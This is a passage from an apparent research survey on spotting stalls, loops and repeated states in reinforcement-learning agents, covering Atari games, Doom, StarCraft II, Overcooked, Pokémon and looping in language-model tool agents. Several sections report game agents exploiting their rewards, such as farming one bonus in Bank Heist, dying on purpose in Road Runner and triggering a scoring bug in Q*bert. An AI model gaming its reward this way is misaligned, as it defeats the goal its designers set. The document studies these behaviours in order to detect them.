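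Agreement between algorithms is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is sound. An observer who used the A2C agent as the reference policy for the evolution-strategy agent would have found little difference in the states they visited and missed the fault in both. Differences are also weak evidence of a fault, since different ways of learning often lead agents to visit different states. In most of the 13 games tested, the classifier could usually tell the algorithms apart, and its average F-1 score was above 0.9 in nine of them.

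A search for repeated behaviour could have flagged the wrong agent. In a separate map of the Ape-X agent's network activity, one cluster contained a series of actions that the agent repeated to surface and refill its oxygen. The A2C agent's map instead had a cluster for running out of oxygen. The better agent here keeps returning to the same place, while the A2C agent's fault shows up as a missing visit to the surface and as rollouts that all end the same way.

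The evidence is a region that the agent does not visit, as with the Seaquest agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied, which never went to the bottom third of the screen.

### Breakout: an agent that waits for a ball

Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) built *DQNViz*, a visual tool for following a deep Q-network through its training, with Breakout as the main example. It plots the paddle's position over time and marks each action, reward and lost life. It also cuts the games into short segments and groups those with similar paddle movements, which helps a person notice the agent's habits.

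Once someone has noticed a habit, the tool can search for it in the rest of the record. It writes the agent's actions as a string of digits, in which 0 means doing nothing and 2 and 3 are the two directions. The user describes the habit with a *regular expression*, a pattern for matching text. For example, `0{30,}` finds at least 30 idle steps in a row, and `(20*30*){5,}` finds places where the agent moves one way and then the other at least five times in a row, with any number of idle steps in between. Wang and colleagues call the first habit "repeating" and the second "hesitating".

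*Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning* (Gou, Yang and Zhang, 2019), a patent application by two members of the same team and a colleague, describes the experiments in more detail. In one case, the mix of rewards looked unusual in the 37th of 200 training stages, and the movement chart showed the agent repeatedly hesitating and standing still. The mix of rewards had improved by the next stage.

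The clearest stall appeared when Gou and colleagues tested a trained agent without random actions. In ordinary tests, a random action replaced the agent's own choice on 5 per cent of steps. To test whether a well-trained agent could do without these interruptions, they ran it for 25,000 steps with none. It played well for about 1,080 steps, scoring 374 points and losing one life, then did nothing for about 15,000 steps. A replay showed the paddle near the middle of the screen and no ball, because the agent never pressed the fire button to launch one. The game eventually crashed, so the last part of the recording is not evidence about the policy.

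This stay took up about 60 per cent of the recording, and almost any measure of dwell time would have detected it. The ordinary tests had hidden it because 5 per cent of the agent's actions in them were random. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the four available, the agent presses fire by chance on one step in 80. An agent that would otherwise wait forever then waits about 80 steps on average, which is easy to overlook in a game lasting 1,500 steps.

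#### A detector for repeated moves

Gou and colleagues next tried inserting random actions only when the agent seemed stuck. Their program inserted one if, over the last 20 steps, the agent had earned no reward and had repeated one action throughout, or had gone through the same pattern of two to seven actions at least three times.

The detector ended the idle spells, sometimes at the second attempt because the first random action was also to do nothing. But the agent then fell into a longer loop, in which the paddle moved back and forth between the left edge and the middle and the ball retraced the same path about every 50 steps. The detector missed this loop because it checked only for patterns of up to seven steps. Zahavy and colleagues had found a similar loop from their map.

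Shortening the window to ten steps allowed the detector to find the run of left moves that began each lap, but the random actions it inserted were not enough to break the loop. The detector worked when it searched for patterns of up to 50 steps within a window of 100 and acted after two repeats. The researchers chose 50 because it is close to the longest time the ball takes to travel from the paddle to the bricks and back.

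Matching states instead of actions might have avoided this trial and error. No bricks were breaking and the score was not changing, so the same frames should have repeated on every lap. A program that checked for repeated frames would not have needed the lap length in advance.

The table gives averages over ten tests of 25,000 steps each, as Wang and colleagues report them.

| Source of random actions | Random actions | Games played | Total points |
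| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of all steps | 1,269 | 16.6 | 4,199 |
| 2% of all steps | 492 | 9.9 | 3,781 |
| Pattern detector | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899 |

The agent earned 30 per cent more points when the detector chose the timing of its random actions than when they came at a fixed rate of 2 per cent, with almost the same number of random actions in both cases. The agent with the 2 per cent rate also played the fewest games. An agent can play fewer games because it is skilled and survives longer, or because it spends time waiting for a ball, when it cannot lose lives.

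This is the best evidence from Atari that finding repeated behaviour is useful, but it comes from one agent in one game. The researchers also adjusted the detector after watching that agent fail, and they measured points rather than how many of the detector's alarms were correct. The detector acts only when no reward arrives, so it would miss repeated behaviour that earns reward, such as a boat circling a lagoon for points.

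### Agents that refuse to play

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) tried to make Atari scores comparable. Other researchers had stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted agents to play until they lost, as human record holders do, but some games then stalled and never finished.

Agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall. Random play at the start of training loses many more points than it wins, so the agent does better by not acting, which in Tennis means not serving. The resulting scores can look like progress. Random play in Tennis averages −23.9 points, and the beginner whose scores serve as the usual human baseline averaged −8.3. Rainbow-IQN, the stronger of the two agents that Toromanoff and colleagues trained, averaged −0.03, as we would expect from an agent that seldom starts a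 rally. In Pitfall, Rainbow-IQN averaged −21, compared with −265 for random play and 6,464 for the beginner.

An agent that never serves appears in a visit record as one very long stay. As with the parked car that avoids a crash penalty, the stay alone does not show whether the reward or the training caused the behaviour.

Toromanoff and colleagues also report that agents in Breakout and many other games can get stuck for a long time because they don't press the button that starts play. Their tests used *sticky actions*, which means that at each step there was a 25 per cent chance that the console would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Sticky actions can break a precisely timed loop, but they don't free an idle agent, because its previous action was also to do nothing.

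#### Stalls caused by the emulator

Some stalls came from a bug in the emulator, the software that imitates the console, rather than from the agent. The bug froze Battle Zone consistently and Yars' Revenge less often. Toromanoff and colleagues discovered these freezes by chance. More than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

When an agent stays in one state for a long time, random actions can help show whether the policy or the environment is responsible. In Breakout, the agent gets unstuck as soon as a random action is "fire", so that stall depends on the policy. If no action has any effect for hours, the observer should suspect the environment. The two cases look the same in a visit record alone, because in both the agent stays in one state indefinitely.

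To limit stalling, Toromanoff and colleagues ended any game in which the agent had gone five minutes, or 18,000 frames, without a reward. They applied this rule in both training and testing, with an overall limit of 100 hours. The rule saves computing time and stops one frozen game from ruining a training run. But it doesn't remove the incentive to stall, because an agent that never serves still finishes with zero points, which is better than losing.

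### Agents that play forever

With the shorter limits removed, some agents kept scoring for the full 100 hours. Rainbow-IQN did so in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. In Asteroids it did so in all five training runs, while the other agent, Rainbow, did so in none.

These agents had become good enough never to lose, and the games have no final level to end play. Their recordings would contain an enormous number of repeat visits because the same kinds of attack return hour after hour, but nothing suggests that the agents were doing anything wrong. A revisit rate that indicates a fault in Breakout may therefore reflect skilled play in Atlantis.

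The time limit also affects how good such agents look. With a five-minute limit, Rainbow-IQN did not beat the human world record in any game. With no fixed limit, it beat the record in four games, including the three it could play forever.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent can play very well while its score seems to collapse. When an agent reaches a million points in Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million. Toromanoff and colleagues saw an agent's scores climb to a million and then jump between zero and a million because it was playing almost perfectly and passing a million several times before it died. The scores looked as if the policy had broken down, but a record of the agent's movements would have shown no breakdown. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

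### Loops that keep paying

The five-minute rule can't detect an agent that repeats itself for reward. In Bank Heist, the player drives a car around a maze and robs banks. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent took the same bonus over and over until time ran out, because it had learned that bonuses reappear when the level changes. They describe very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agent found these loops quickly and spent the rest of its training on them.

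Anyone who compared the scores with the ordinary human baseline would have seen no reason for alarm. The table shows Rainbow-IQN's average score on three of these games after 200 million frames of training. The last column shows how far the agent progressed from the random-play score towards the world record.

| Game | Beginner | Rainbow-IQN | World record | Progress towards record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
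| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 9,567 | 1,424,600 | 0.7% |
| Krull | 2,666 | 9,410 | 104,100 | 7.6% |
| Tutankham | 168 | 288 | 5,384 | 5.1% |

The agent outscored the beginner in all three games, by a factor of more than three in two of them, but scored far below the record. A low percentage does not by itself indicate a loop, since half of all the games were at about 3 per cent or lower, for reasons that included poor exploration. Toromanoff and colleagues do not report whether every training run in these games ended in a loop, so some of the points may come from agents that did not loop.

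The Rackspace blog post *Visualizing deep RL performance* describes the same behaviour in a Bank Heist agent trained with a different algorithm. Reward per game rose steadily, as it would for an agent learning normally, but a video showed the car repeatedly collecting one bonus until it ran out of fuel.

Bank Heist is a good candidate for a revisit detector that counts the car's positions together with the reward collected at each. This count should expose a habit of repeatedly collecting the bonus, because so much of the total reward would come from that one kind of event. Comparing whole frames could miss the habit if the maze on the screen changes with the level, since each collection of the bonus could then look new. Counting levels might even suggest steady progress.

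#### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs from floor to floor to rescue her joey while monkeys try to stop her. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents that stay on a lower floor and punch monkeys for points instead of climbing to the joey.

An observer could detect this fault from the kangaroo's height alone, because the agent would spend nearly all its time on one floor and little or none on the floors above. Measuring how long the agent stays at each exact position would be less useful, since it keeps moving while it fights. If each floor is treated as a single region, hundreds of these short visits count as one long stay.

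Toromanoff and colleagues suggest that reward clipping, which helped explain why a Seaquest agent neglected divers, may also contribute here. If reaching a new level earns no more than a small reward on the current one, staying on the current level may be close to optimal under the training reward.

### Deaths on purpose and a scoring bug

William Saunders and colleagues reported in 2017 that agents playing Road Runner learned to die on purpose so they could replay part of the first level. Dying gives the agent another chance to collect points it already knows how to reach, even though losing a life normally looks like a failure.

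This loop includes a death, which makes it easy to miss in the data. Many researchers treat each lost life as the end of an episode during training. If an observer splits the recordings at the same points, the agent appears to go through part of the level once in each rollout and then die. Its return to earlier positions is visible only when each recording covers a whole game.

In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter described an agent that found a bug in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. The agent, trained with an evolution strategy, finished the first level and then hopped around in a way that looked random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the cubes blink and raised the score to nearly a million points.

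Because the hops were spread over the pyramid, this agent could appear to explore thoroughly when judged by a measure such as entropy. The better clues are its unusually long stay on one level and its much faster scoring than in normal play. To detect both, an observer would need to record the level and the reward as well as the position.

#### Faults with no loop at all

Some faults in Atari agents don't involve an obvious long stay in one state or repeated returns to it. In Bowling, a perfect game of strikes earns a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent can collect more clipped reward by knocking pins down a few at a time, so it learns to avoid strikes and spares. Rainbow-IQN averaged 30 points, compared with 161 for the beginner and 23 for random play. Every player returns to the same lane and releases the ball repeatedly, so counting those visits would not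 reveal the problem.

In the flying game River Raid, agents shoot fuel containers for an immediate reward instead of collecting the fuel, so they die quickly. Their flights are shorter than necessary but otherwise look normal. An observer would have to compare the agents' state visits with those of a player who refuels to find the fault from visits alone.

### How the faults came to light

The table gives the method of discovery for seven of the cases.

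| Case | Trace in the visits | How researchers found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest, no surfacing | Surface missing, same ending each time | Grid of videos, supported by a map of visited states |
| Seaquest, divers neglected | Bottom third of screen missing | Map of network activity |
| Breakout, last few bricks | Frequent returns | Map of network activity, coloured by time |
| Breakout, no ball | One very long stay | Chart of movements, then replay |
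| Breakout, 50-step loop | A return about every 50 steps | Chart of movements, then replay |
| Bank Heist, same bonus | Returns to one kind of event | Video |
| Battle Zone, frozen game | One very long stay | Chance |

People made two of these discoveries from maps of states, two from movement charts, two from videos and one by accident. A person looked at a picture of the agent's behaviour, noticed something odd and, in the Breakout cases, replayed the game to see what it was. No program detected any of the seven faults by checking whether a dwell time or return time had crossed a threshold. Toromanoff and colleagues write that they "discovered" the loops in the other four games but do not explain how.

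None of these studies tested a dwell-time or revisit detector on Atari runs that people had already labelled as faulty or sound, so we can't tell from them what share of faults such a detector would find or how many harmless habits it would flag. The study of the Breakout pattern detector comes closest, but it measured success in points. Another group deliberately gave Atari agents a known flaw by adding hint pixels to the screen, but did so to test visual explanations rather than visit records.

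The cases are also a poor guide to how common each kind of fault is. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers rarely document surprising behaviour formally and mostly share it as anecdotes. Conspicuous stalls and loops are probably over-represented, as with published reward loopholes.

The reports are more useful as counterexamples. A single agent that repeatedly surfaces for air refutes the rule that repetition indicates a fault, and a Tennis agent that does not serve shows that stalling can raise the score. The reports also give detector designers a list of specific behaviours to catch or ignore.

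A proper test would require little new training, because Such and colleagues stored recordings of 2,500 steps from each of their agents, including the frames and the console's memory. People could label these recordings from the video without seeing any visit counts, and researchers could compare the labels with a detector's alarms. The nine Seaquest agents that never surface would supply the first positive examples. They should count as one fault rather than nine, because a detector that catches one will probably catch them all.

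## Evidence from navigation, strategy and role-playing games

An Atari agent usually sees most of its world on one screen. In larger simulated worlds, an agent may see only what is near it or in front of it, so it has to remember where it has been. When it returns to a place, it may have forgotten it or remembered it well.

### Returning to a dead end and returning to food

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a visual tool for examining an agent's memory. The researchers tested it on an agent in a version of the first-person game Doom. The agent had 525 steps to collect four items in a fixed order, and it died if it took one too early. It saw only a 90-degree view ahead and carried a memory of 128 numbers from step to step. The researchers recorded 20 episodes and gave three experts 35 minutes each to explore the recordings.

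One expert, who had designed both the agent and the task, noticed on a chart of actions that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row. A replay showed the agent in a dead end, turning until it faced the way it had come. It had made another series of right turns in the same dead end. The expert concluded that the agent had not stored the dead end in its memory and so returned to it while searching for items.

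The score would hardly reveal this mistake. Each item earns 0.5 points and each step loses 0.0001, so a 50-step detour lowers the score by 0.005 out of a possible 2 points. (Training discouraged delay more strongly because it discounted later rewards.)

Jaunet and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses to test by other means. All three experts concluded that the agent remembered which items it had collected rather than where things were, which fits the explanation. However, the agent might have stored the dead end but not used that information. A researcher could check by training a decoder, a simple model that predicts where the agent has been from the contents of its memory.

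Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used decoders of this kind on agents that had good reason to revisit places. In their environment, ForageWorld, the agent sees only a 9×11 window of a 96×96 grid, and the layout changes every episode. The agent must eat cows, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food patches run out for a while after the agent eats there. The reward depends only on the agent's health, food, water and energy, so it does not directly encourage or discourage revisits.

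Trained agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to known food patches. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of patch and found that agents preferred patches they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. These preferences suggest that the agents were choosing among remembered places rather than repeating a fixed route. But the model counted a choice only if the agent ate at the patch 50 steps later, so it left out trips to empty patches. This may exaggerate the preference for patches with many cows.

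Two further results link this skill to memory. Agents performed much worse when the researchers replaced their recurrent network with one that had no memory. Decoders could also recover an agent's position from its memory for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The researchers had also trained these agents to predict their own position. Without this extra training, the decoders did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large arenas, so the ordinary reward was not enough to teach them to track their position.

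A detector of repeated visits could flag both a dead end and a food patch. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what the agent gained on each visit and whether the place could have changed since the previous visit.

### Waiting and wandering

Long stays in one place are an equally ambiguous sign of unintended behaviour. The trained ForageWorld agents slept for about 26 per cent of their steps, typically in corners, where they met fewer predators. These stays were necessary because the agents could recover energy only by sleeping and could not move while asleep.

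Early in training, the agents often stayed near their starting point for long periods, which was less useful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this "fishing", and it may have brought some food because the cows drift around. After about 20,000 training updates, the agents abruptly began to travel further and make more tools. This change was clear in measures of how far the agents travelled, but only partly visible in the reward curve.

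*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) reports a large group of wandering runs in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command centre and can first capture other buildings, including a Starport, which provides aircraft that the enemy units in this task cannot shoot down. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs each from a hand-written policy, a trained agent and an agent that acted at random.

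| | Hand-written policy | Trained agent | Random agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which it destroyed the command centre | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Runs that reached the time limit | 29% | 64% | 34% |
| Runs in which it lost all its units | 19% | 24% | 63% |
| Time spent advancing towards the command centre | 8% | 28% | 14% |
| Time with the command centre under attack | 23% | 5% | 4% |

The trained agent usually ran out of time, even though it spent more than three times as much of its time advancing on the command centre as the hand-written policy did. Sequeira and colleagues clustered 900 of its runs by the situations it faced and the order of its actions, which gave groups of 535, 205, 158 and 2. In the largest group, the units usually tried to capture one of the other buildings and then wandered around the centre of the map, seemingly avoiding the enemy. A map of their positions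 showed them in the centre late in the runs. The trained agent's groups were less distinct than the hand-written policy's, so the figure of 535 is approximate.

The published rates also imply that the wandering runs almost never succeeded. The agent captured the Starport and used the aircraft in 158 runs, and it destroyed the command centre in 70 per cent of these, or about 111. Its overall success rate of 13 per cent would give about 117 successes in 900 runs, leaving only a few for the other groups.

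Sequeira and colleagues attribute the wandering to indecision rather than a learned strategy. They searched for logical rules that described the trained agent's runs better than the random agent's, and none of the best rules described the wandering. This is weak evidence because the rules could use only 51 features, none of which recorded whether the agent was in the centre of the map.

Wandering may also have earned more reward than fighting when the agent had no aircraft, because it lost 1 point per step and further points for each unit destroyed. Researchers could test this by restarting some of the wandering runs, forcing the units to attack, and comparing the returns.

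The hand-written policy won four times as often as the trained agent, even though its units stayed at their starting point, or captured a building and then stopped, in 224 of its 900 clustered runs. Staying still was therefore not a fault in itself, and the policy's last rule is to do nothing if no attack looks favourable.

### When no known purpose explains the behaviour

Another way to find suspicious stretches of behaviour is to look for times when the agent does not seem to be working towards anything. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They watched each agent for 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and described each state by a few facts, such as what the cook is holding and whether a pot is ready. Their *policy graph* records how often the agent takes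 each action in each described state and which state follows, so it is a Markov chain estimated from rollouts.

An observer then lists some desires, each consisting of an action and the states in which it would be useful, such as delivering soup at the serving counter. The agent's *intention* $I_d(s)$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil desire $d$ from state $s$. In states where it cannot yet fulfil the desire,

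$$I_d(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, I_d(s')$$

Suppose a cook with soup reaches the serving counter 80 per cent of the time, delivers the soup on 90 per cent of those occasions, and otherwise never delivers it. Its intention to deliver is the probability that it delivers the soup, 0.72. The observer recognises an intention only if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

In one run, a counter separated the agent from its partner, a network trained to imitate human players. The partner had to pass onions and plates across the counter. From about step 200 to 280, the agent had no recognised intention. Both pots held soup and the agent needed a plate, but the partner kept passing onions.

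From about step 300, the agent stood beside the serving area with soup in its hands and an onion on the counter in front of it. It alternated between turning and trying to pick up the onion, and never delivered the soup. Some of this happened in a state that had not appeared in the policy graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while holding soup.

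The agent's wait for a plate and its failure to deliver could look alike in a record of its positions alone. The partner caused the wait. The failure to deliver was a policy bug, probably triggered by the partner's surplus onions. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to record what both cooks were holding and what was on the counter.

A pair can also score well when one agent contributes nothing. In another kitchen, each cook had a separate area with everything needed to make soup. A pair of the same kind averaged 102 points, compared with 4 for a random agent paired with a trained partner, but the human imitator did all the work. The other cook never reached a state in which it could add an onion to a pot or deliver soup.

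This cook had developed some habits, though not useful ones, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are not quite accurate in calling its behaviour random. The average entropy of its actions in a given state was 1.86 bits, compared with 2.58 for an agent that chose among the six actions at random.

An agent can do its job without having a recognised intention. In the simplest kitchen, the best pair averaged 388 points, even though the cook that specialised in delivery had a recognised intention only about 15 per cent of the time and seemed idle for much of the rest. The researchers had listed only three desires: starting a soup, adding to one and delivering it. A cook that only passed onions across the counter would never fulfil any of them.

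### Counting loops automatically

*PokeRL* reports that early agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for moving. The published reward still gives 0.2 points per unit of distance moved in any direction. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would yield a discounted total of about 200 points before any penalties, compared with 20 for reaching the tall grass that ends the exploration stage. The episode time limit lowers the first figure, but the incentive to loop is clear.

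To discourage loops, the reward function included a small penalty when an agent visited a tile more than three times in an episode and a larger one after five visits. It also penalised the agent for repeating a pattern of button presses or for continually returning close to an earlier position. Most penalties were between 0.02 and 0.2 points because larger ones had made training collapse.

The researchers count an episode as a loop if the agent visits any one tile more than ten times. By that definition, loops fell from 41.2 per cent of 1,000 episodes to 4.7 per cent.

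This drop is less impressive than it looks, because the penalties apply to almost exactly the behaviour that the definition counts. An agent could also loop without meeting the definition by walking in a larger circle. In a 300-step episode, it could go round a loop of 30 tiles ten times without visiting any tile more than ten times. With the penalties, agents reached the tall grass in about 60 per cent of episodes, but *PokeRL* gives no success rate without them, so it is unclear how much the reduction in loops helped the agents make progress.

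Another experiment gave the agents a map of the tiles they had already visited. The average number of steps per distinct position fell from 4.8 to 3.1, so the revisit rate fell from roughly 79 to 68 per cent. This suggests that some revisits happened because the agents couldn't remember where they had been. A penalty on revisits would have provided weaker evidence, because it might have reduced them without giving the agents the information they lacked. In ForageWorld, such a penalty could also discourage the agent from returning to food.

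#### Repeated states as a warning during training

In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that monitors training and warns developers of likely faults. One check looks for repeated states in the last 20 per cent of training episodes, either within an episode or across successive ones. Such repetition may mean the agent is stuck in a local optimum and needs to explore more.

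The tool correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults in 11 programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Bouchoucha and colleagues combine all the tool's checks in this result and give none for repeated states alone. Nine of the programs trained agents for CartPole, where four continuous numbers describe the state, so exact repeats should be rare. Most of the faults were errors in the learning procedure, such as not updating a network often enough, and none was a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour.

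Fifteen developers also tried to find five faults that the researchers had planted in a CartPole program. They found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes without the tool, and another 3.13 in 10 minutes with it. Everyone worked without the tool first, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the program better. The planted faults concerned the network's starting values, its updates and the rate of exploration, so this experiment also provides little evidence about the repeated-state check.

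Neither evaluation measured the false alarm rate. This matters because a well-trained deterministic agent with a fixed start may repeat its path in every episode, and the check could wrongly flag that repetition as unintended behaviour.

### Faults in the game itself

Some of the Pokémon agents spun on the spot when they chose to move. In Pokémon Red, the first press of a direction button turns the character and the second moves it, but the original set-up sent only one press per action. A map of positions would show a complete stall, although the fault lay in the software connecting the agent to the game.

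Game testers look for such faults deliberately. Sestini and colleagues (2022) developed curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories (CCPT), which trains agents to explore a three-dimensional game near routes that its designers have demonstrated. These demonstrations serve as the reference policy. If an agent reaches the goal by a path unlike them, it may have found a missing wall or an unintended shortcut. The designers then repair the game rather than the agent.

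### What positions added to the score

The table compares what the scores and the movement records showed in five of these environments, and what would help to establish the cause.

| Environment | Score | Movement record | Evidence needed to explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom | Almost unchanged by a detour | Two visits to one dead end | Whether the memory contains the dead end |
| ForageWorld | Improves during training | A change from waiting to travelling, then selective returns | What each patch offers and what the agent remembers |
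| StarCraft II | 13% of runs succeed | Units wander in the centre | What the agent would earn by attacking |
| Overcooked | 102 points for the pair | One cook never in a position to help | Each cook's contribution |
| Pokémon Red | Small rewards for pacing | Many visits to a few tiles | Success rates with and without penalties |

In these cases, researchers seldom got their first clue from agents' positions, and a visit count alone never led them to an unsuspected fault in a finished policy. The Doom expert began with a chart of actions, and Sequeira and colleagues drew their maps only after clustering the StarCraft II runs by situation and action. In Overcooked, the researchers used a graph of intentions over time to find where to look. *PokeRL* counted visits directly, but its researchers already knew that their agents looped.

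## Repeated states in language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, such as a file search, a terminal command or a web browser, and reading the results. In a simulated household or a puzzle, an observer can read the environment's state and count visits to each state. But when an agent browses the web or edits a large program, the full state includes every page and file it might touch, and nobody records all of that. Each tool call, paired with its result, is usually used in place of the state.

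Most of the agents in these studies are general-purpose models used as released. Developers had trained some of them partly by reinforcement learning. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, which was taught to reason this way. But the studies did not train these models on the test tasks, so a faulty task reward is unlikely to explain their loops. The main exceptions are versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that *DeLoop* trained by reinforcement learning, some with a penalty for repeats.

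### Counting repeats in a run

*DeLoop* writes this pair as a signature, with $a_t$ for the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ for its result:

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

The function $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step $t$ is a repeat if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. A model's loop rate is the share of its runs that contain at least one repeat.

*TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for language-model agents, uses environment states instead. Its cycles include single actions that change nothing, and no cycle may contain a smaller one. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent has just completed an identical one, with the same states and actions. If a loop runs from step $i$ to step $j$, the loop ratio is

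$$\text{LR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{loops}} (j-i)}{\text{total number of actions}}$$

The sequence below adapts a run from *DeLoop* in which the agent counts groups of online servers on a grid. For the loop ratio, the state is the set of servers the agent has marked as visited.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Repeat in *DeLoop* | Loop in *TIDE* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Find an unvisited server from (3,0) | (3,0) | no | no |
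| 2 | Show the number of groups so far | 2 | no | no |
| 3 | Find an unvisited server from (3,0) | (3,0) | yes | no |
| 4 | Find an unvisited server from (3,0) | (3,0) | yes | yes |
| 5 | Mark (3,0) as visited | done | no | no |
| 6 | Find an unvisited server from (3,0) | (3,4) | no | no |

The first rule finds two repeats, so this is a looping run. The loop ratio is one in six, or 17 per cent, because another action separates steps 1 and 3. Neither rule flags step 6, where the same call returns a new result.

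The formula and the pseudocode in *TIDE* give different results for loops of two or more steps. If an agent moves back and forth between A and B for seven actions, the formula counts eight loop steps, because it includes overlapping cycles (A–B–A, then B–A–B). The pseudocode counts zero, because it requires each cycle to start where the last recorded cycle ended, and an overlapping cycle has always ended after the new one started. If the published ratios come from code that matches the pseudocode, they cover only repeated actions that leave the state unchanged, such as walking into a wall.

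### How often agents loop

The main tests in *DeLoop* use CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. The researchers ran each model with its full history, and again with a limit of about 4,096 tokens. Past that limit, the model replaced older steps with its own summary. The last column gives results after the training described below, also with summaries.

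| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries | Loop rate, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | 2.0% |

Summaries made all three Qwen3 models loop more but had no effect on Llama. They also affected Google's Gemini models. On the tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1 per cent of runs with its full history and in 61.9 per cent with summaries.

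Forgetting explains part of this repetition. The researchers took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and removed the record of its latest tool call. The model then repeated the call 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent when the record was present. But even with summaries, in a quarter of its runs the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six Qwen3 and Gemini models compared. For Qwen3-8B, 85 per cent of looping runs failed, against 68 per cent of the rest. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 48 per cent of looping runs failing against 12 per cent of the rest.

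Hard tasks may produce both loops and failure, so a link between the two does not show that loops cause failure. In Qwen3-8B's runs with full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with an exact repeat as in runs without one. They were 2.00 times as high when the agent had repeated a call and received a new result, which is often a sensible thing to do. Runs with near-duplicate calls, such as the same search with slightly different arguments, had lower odds of failure than runs without them, so counting these calls as repeats could reverse the apparent link with failure.

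*TIDE* tested 17 models on stacking blocks, crossing a grid with holes (FrozenLake), Sudoku, household tasks and online shopping. The table gives the loop ratios of eight of these models.

| Model | Shopping | FrozenLake | Blocks | Household | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 17.5% | 63.3% | 51.0% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7% | 32.0% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 22.5% |
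| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 5.7% | 37.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Phi-4 | 2.6% | 24.3% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 21.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 35.7% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The strongest models hardly looped on these tasks. The paper concludes that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but in its own figures the larger Qwen3 model looped more in FrozenLake. Extra reasoning doesn't always reduce looping either. Phi-4-reasoning looped far less than Phi-4 in FrozenLake but far more when shopping. Averaging a model's loop ratio over tasks would hide these differences.

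For agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen, *TIDE* treats two screenshots as the same state if an image network gives them a similarity of at least 0.999. By this measure, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B spent 44.8 per cent of its actions on Android phone tasks in loops. In a set of desktop tasks, clicks made up about half of the loop actions for most models. *TIDE* attributes this to the agents' trouble locating the right place on the screen, which led them to keep clicking where nothing happened.

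### Training agents to stop repeating

*DeLoop* trains a model on examples from the agent's own loops. Whenever the agent repeats a call and later does something else, the researchers store a pair, with the repeated call as the bad example and the first different, non-repeating action as the good one. In the server run, the bad example is the search in step 3 and the good one is marking the server in step 5. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the good action more likely relative to the bad one. This needs no reward and no rollouts during training, so it is not reinforcement learning in the sense used so far.

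With 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent and its average run shortened from 15 steps to fewer than five. Its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, while the success rates of the two larger Qwen3 models rose by about seven percentage points each. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call, which reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15 per cent, with a success rate of 24.7 per cent.

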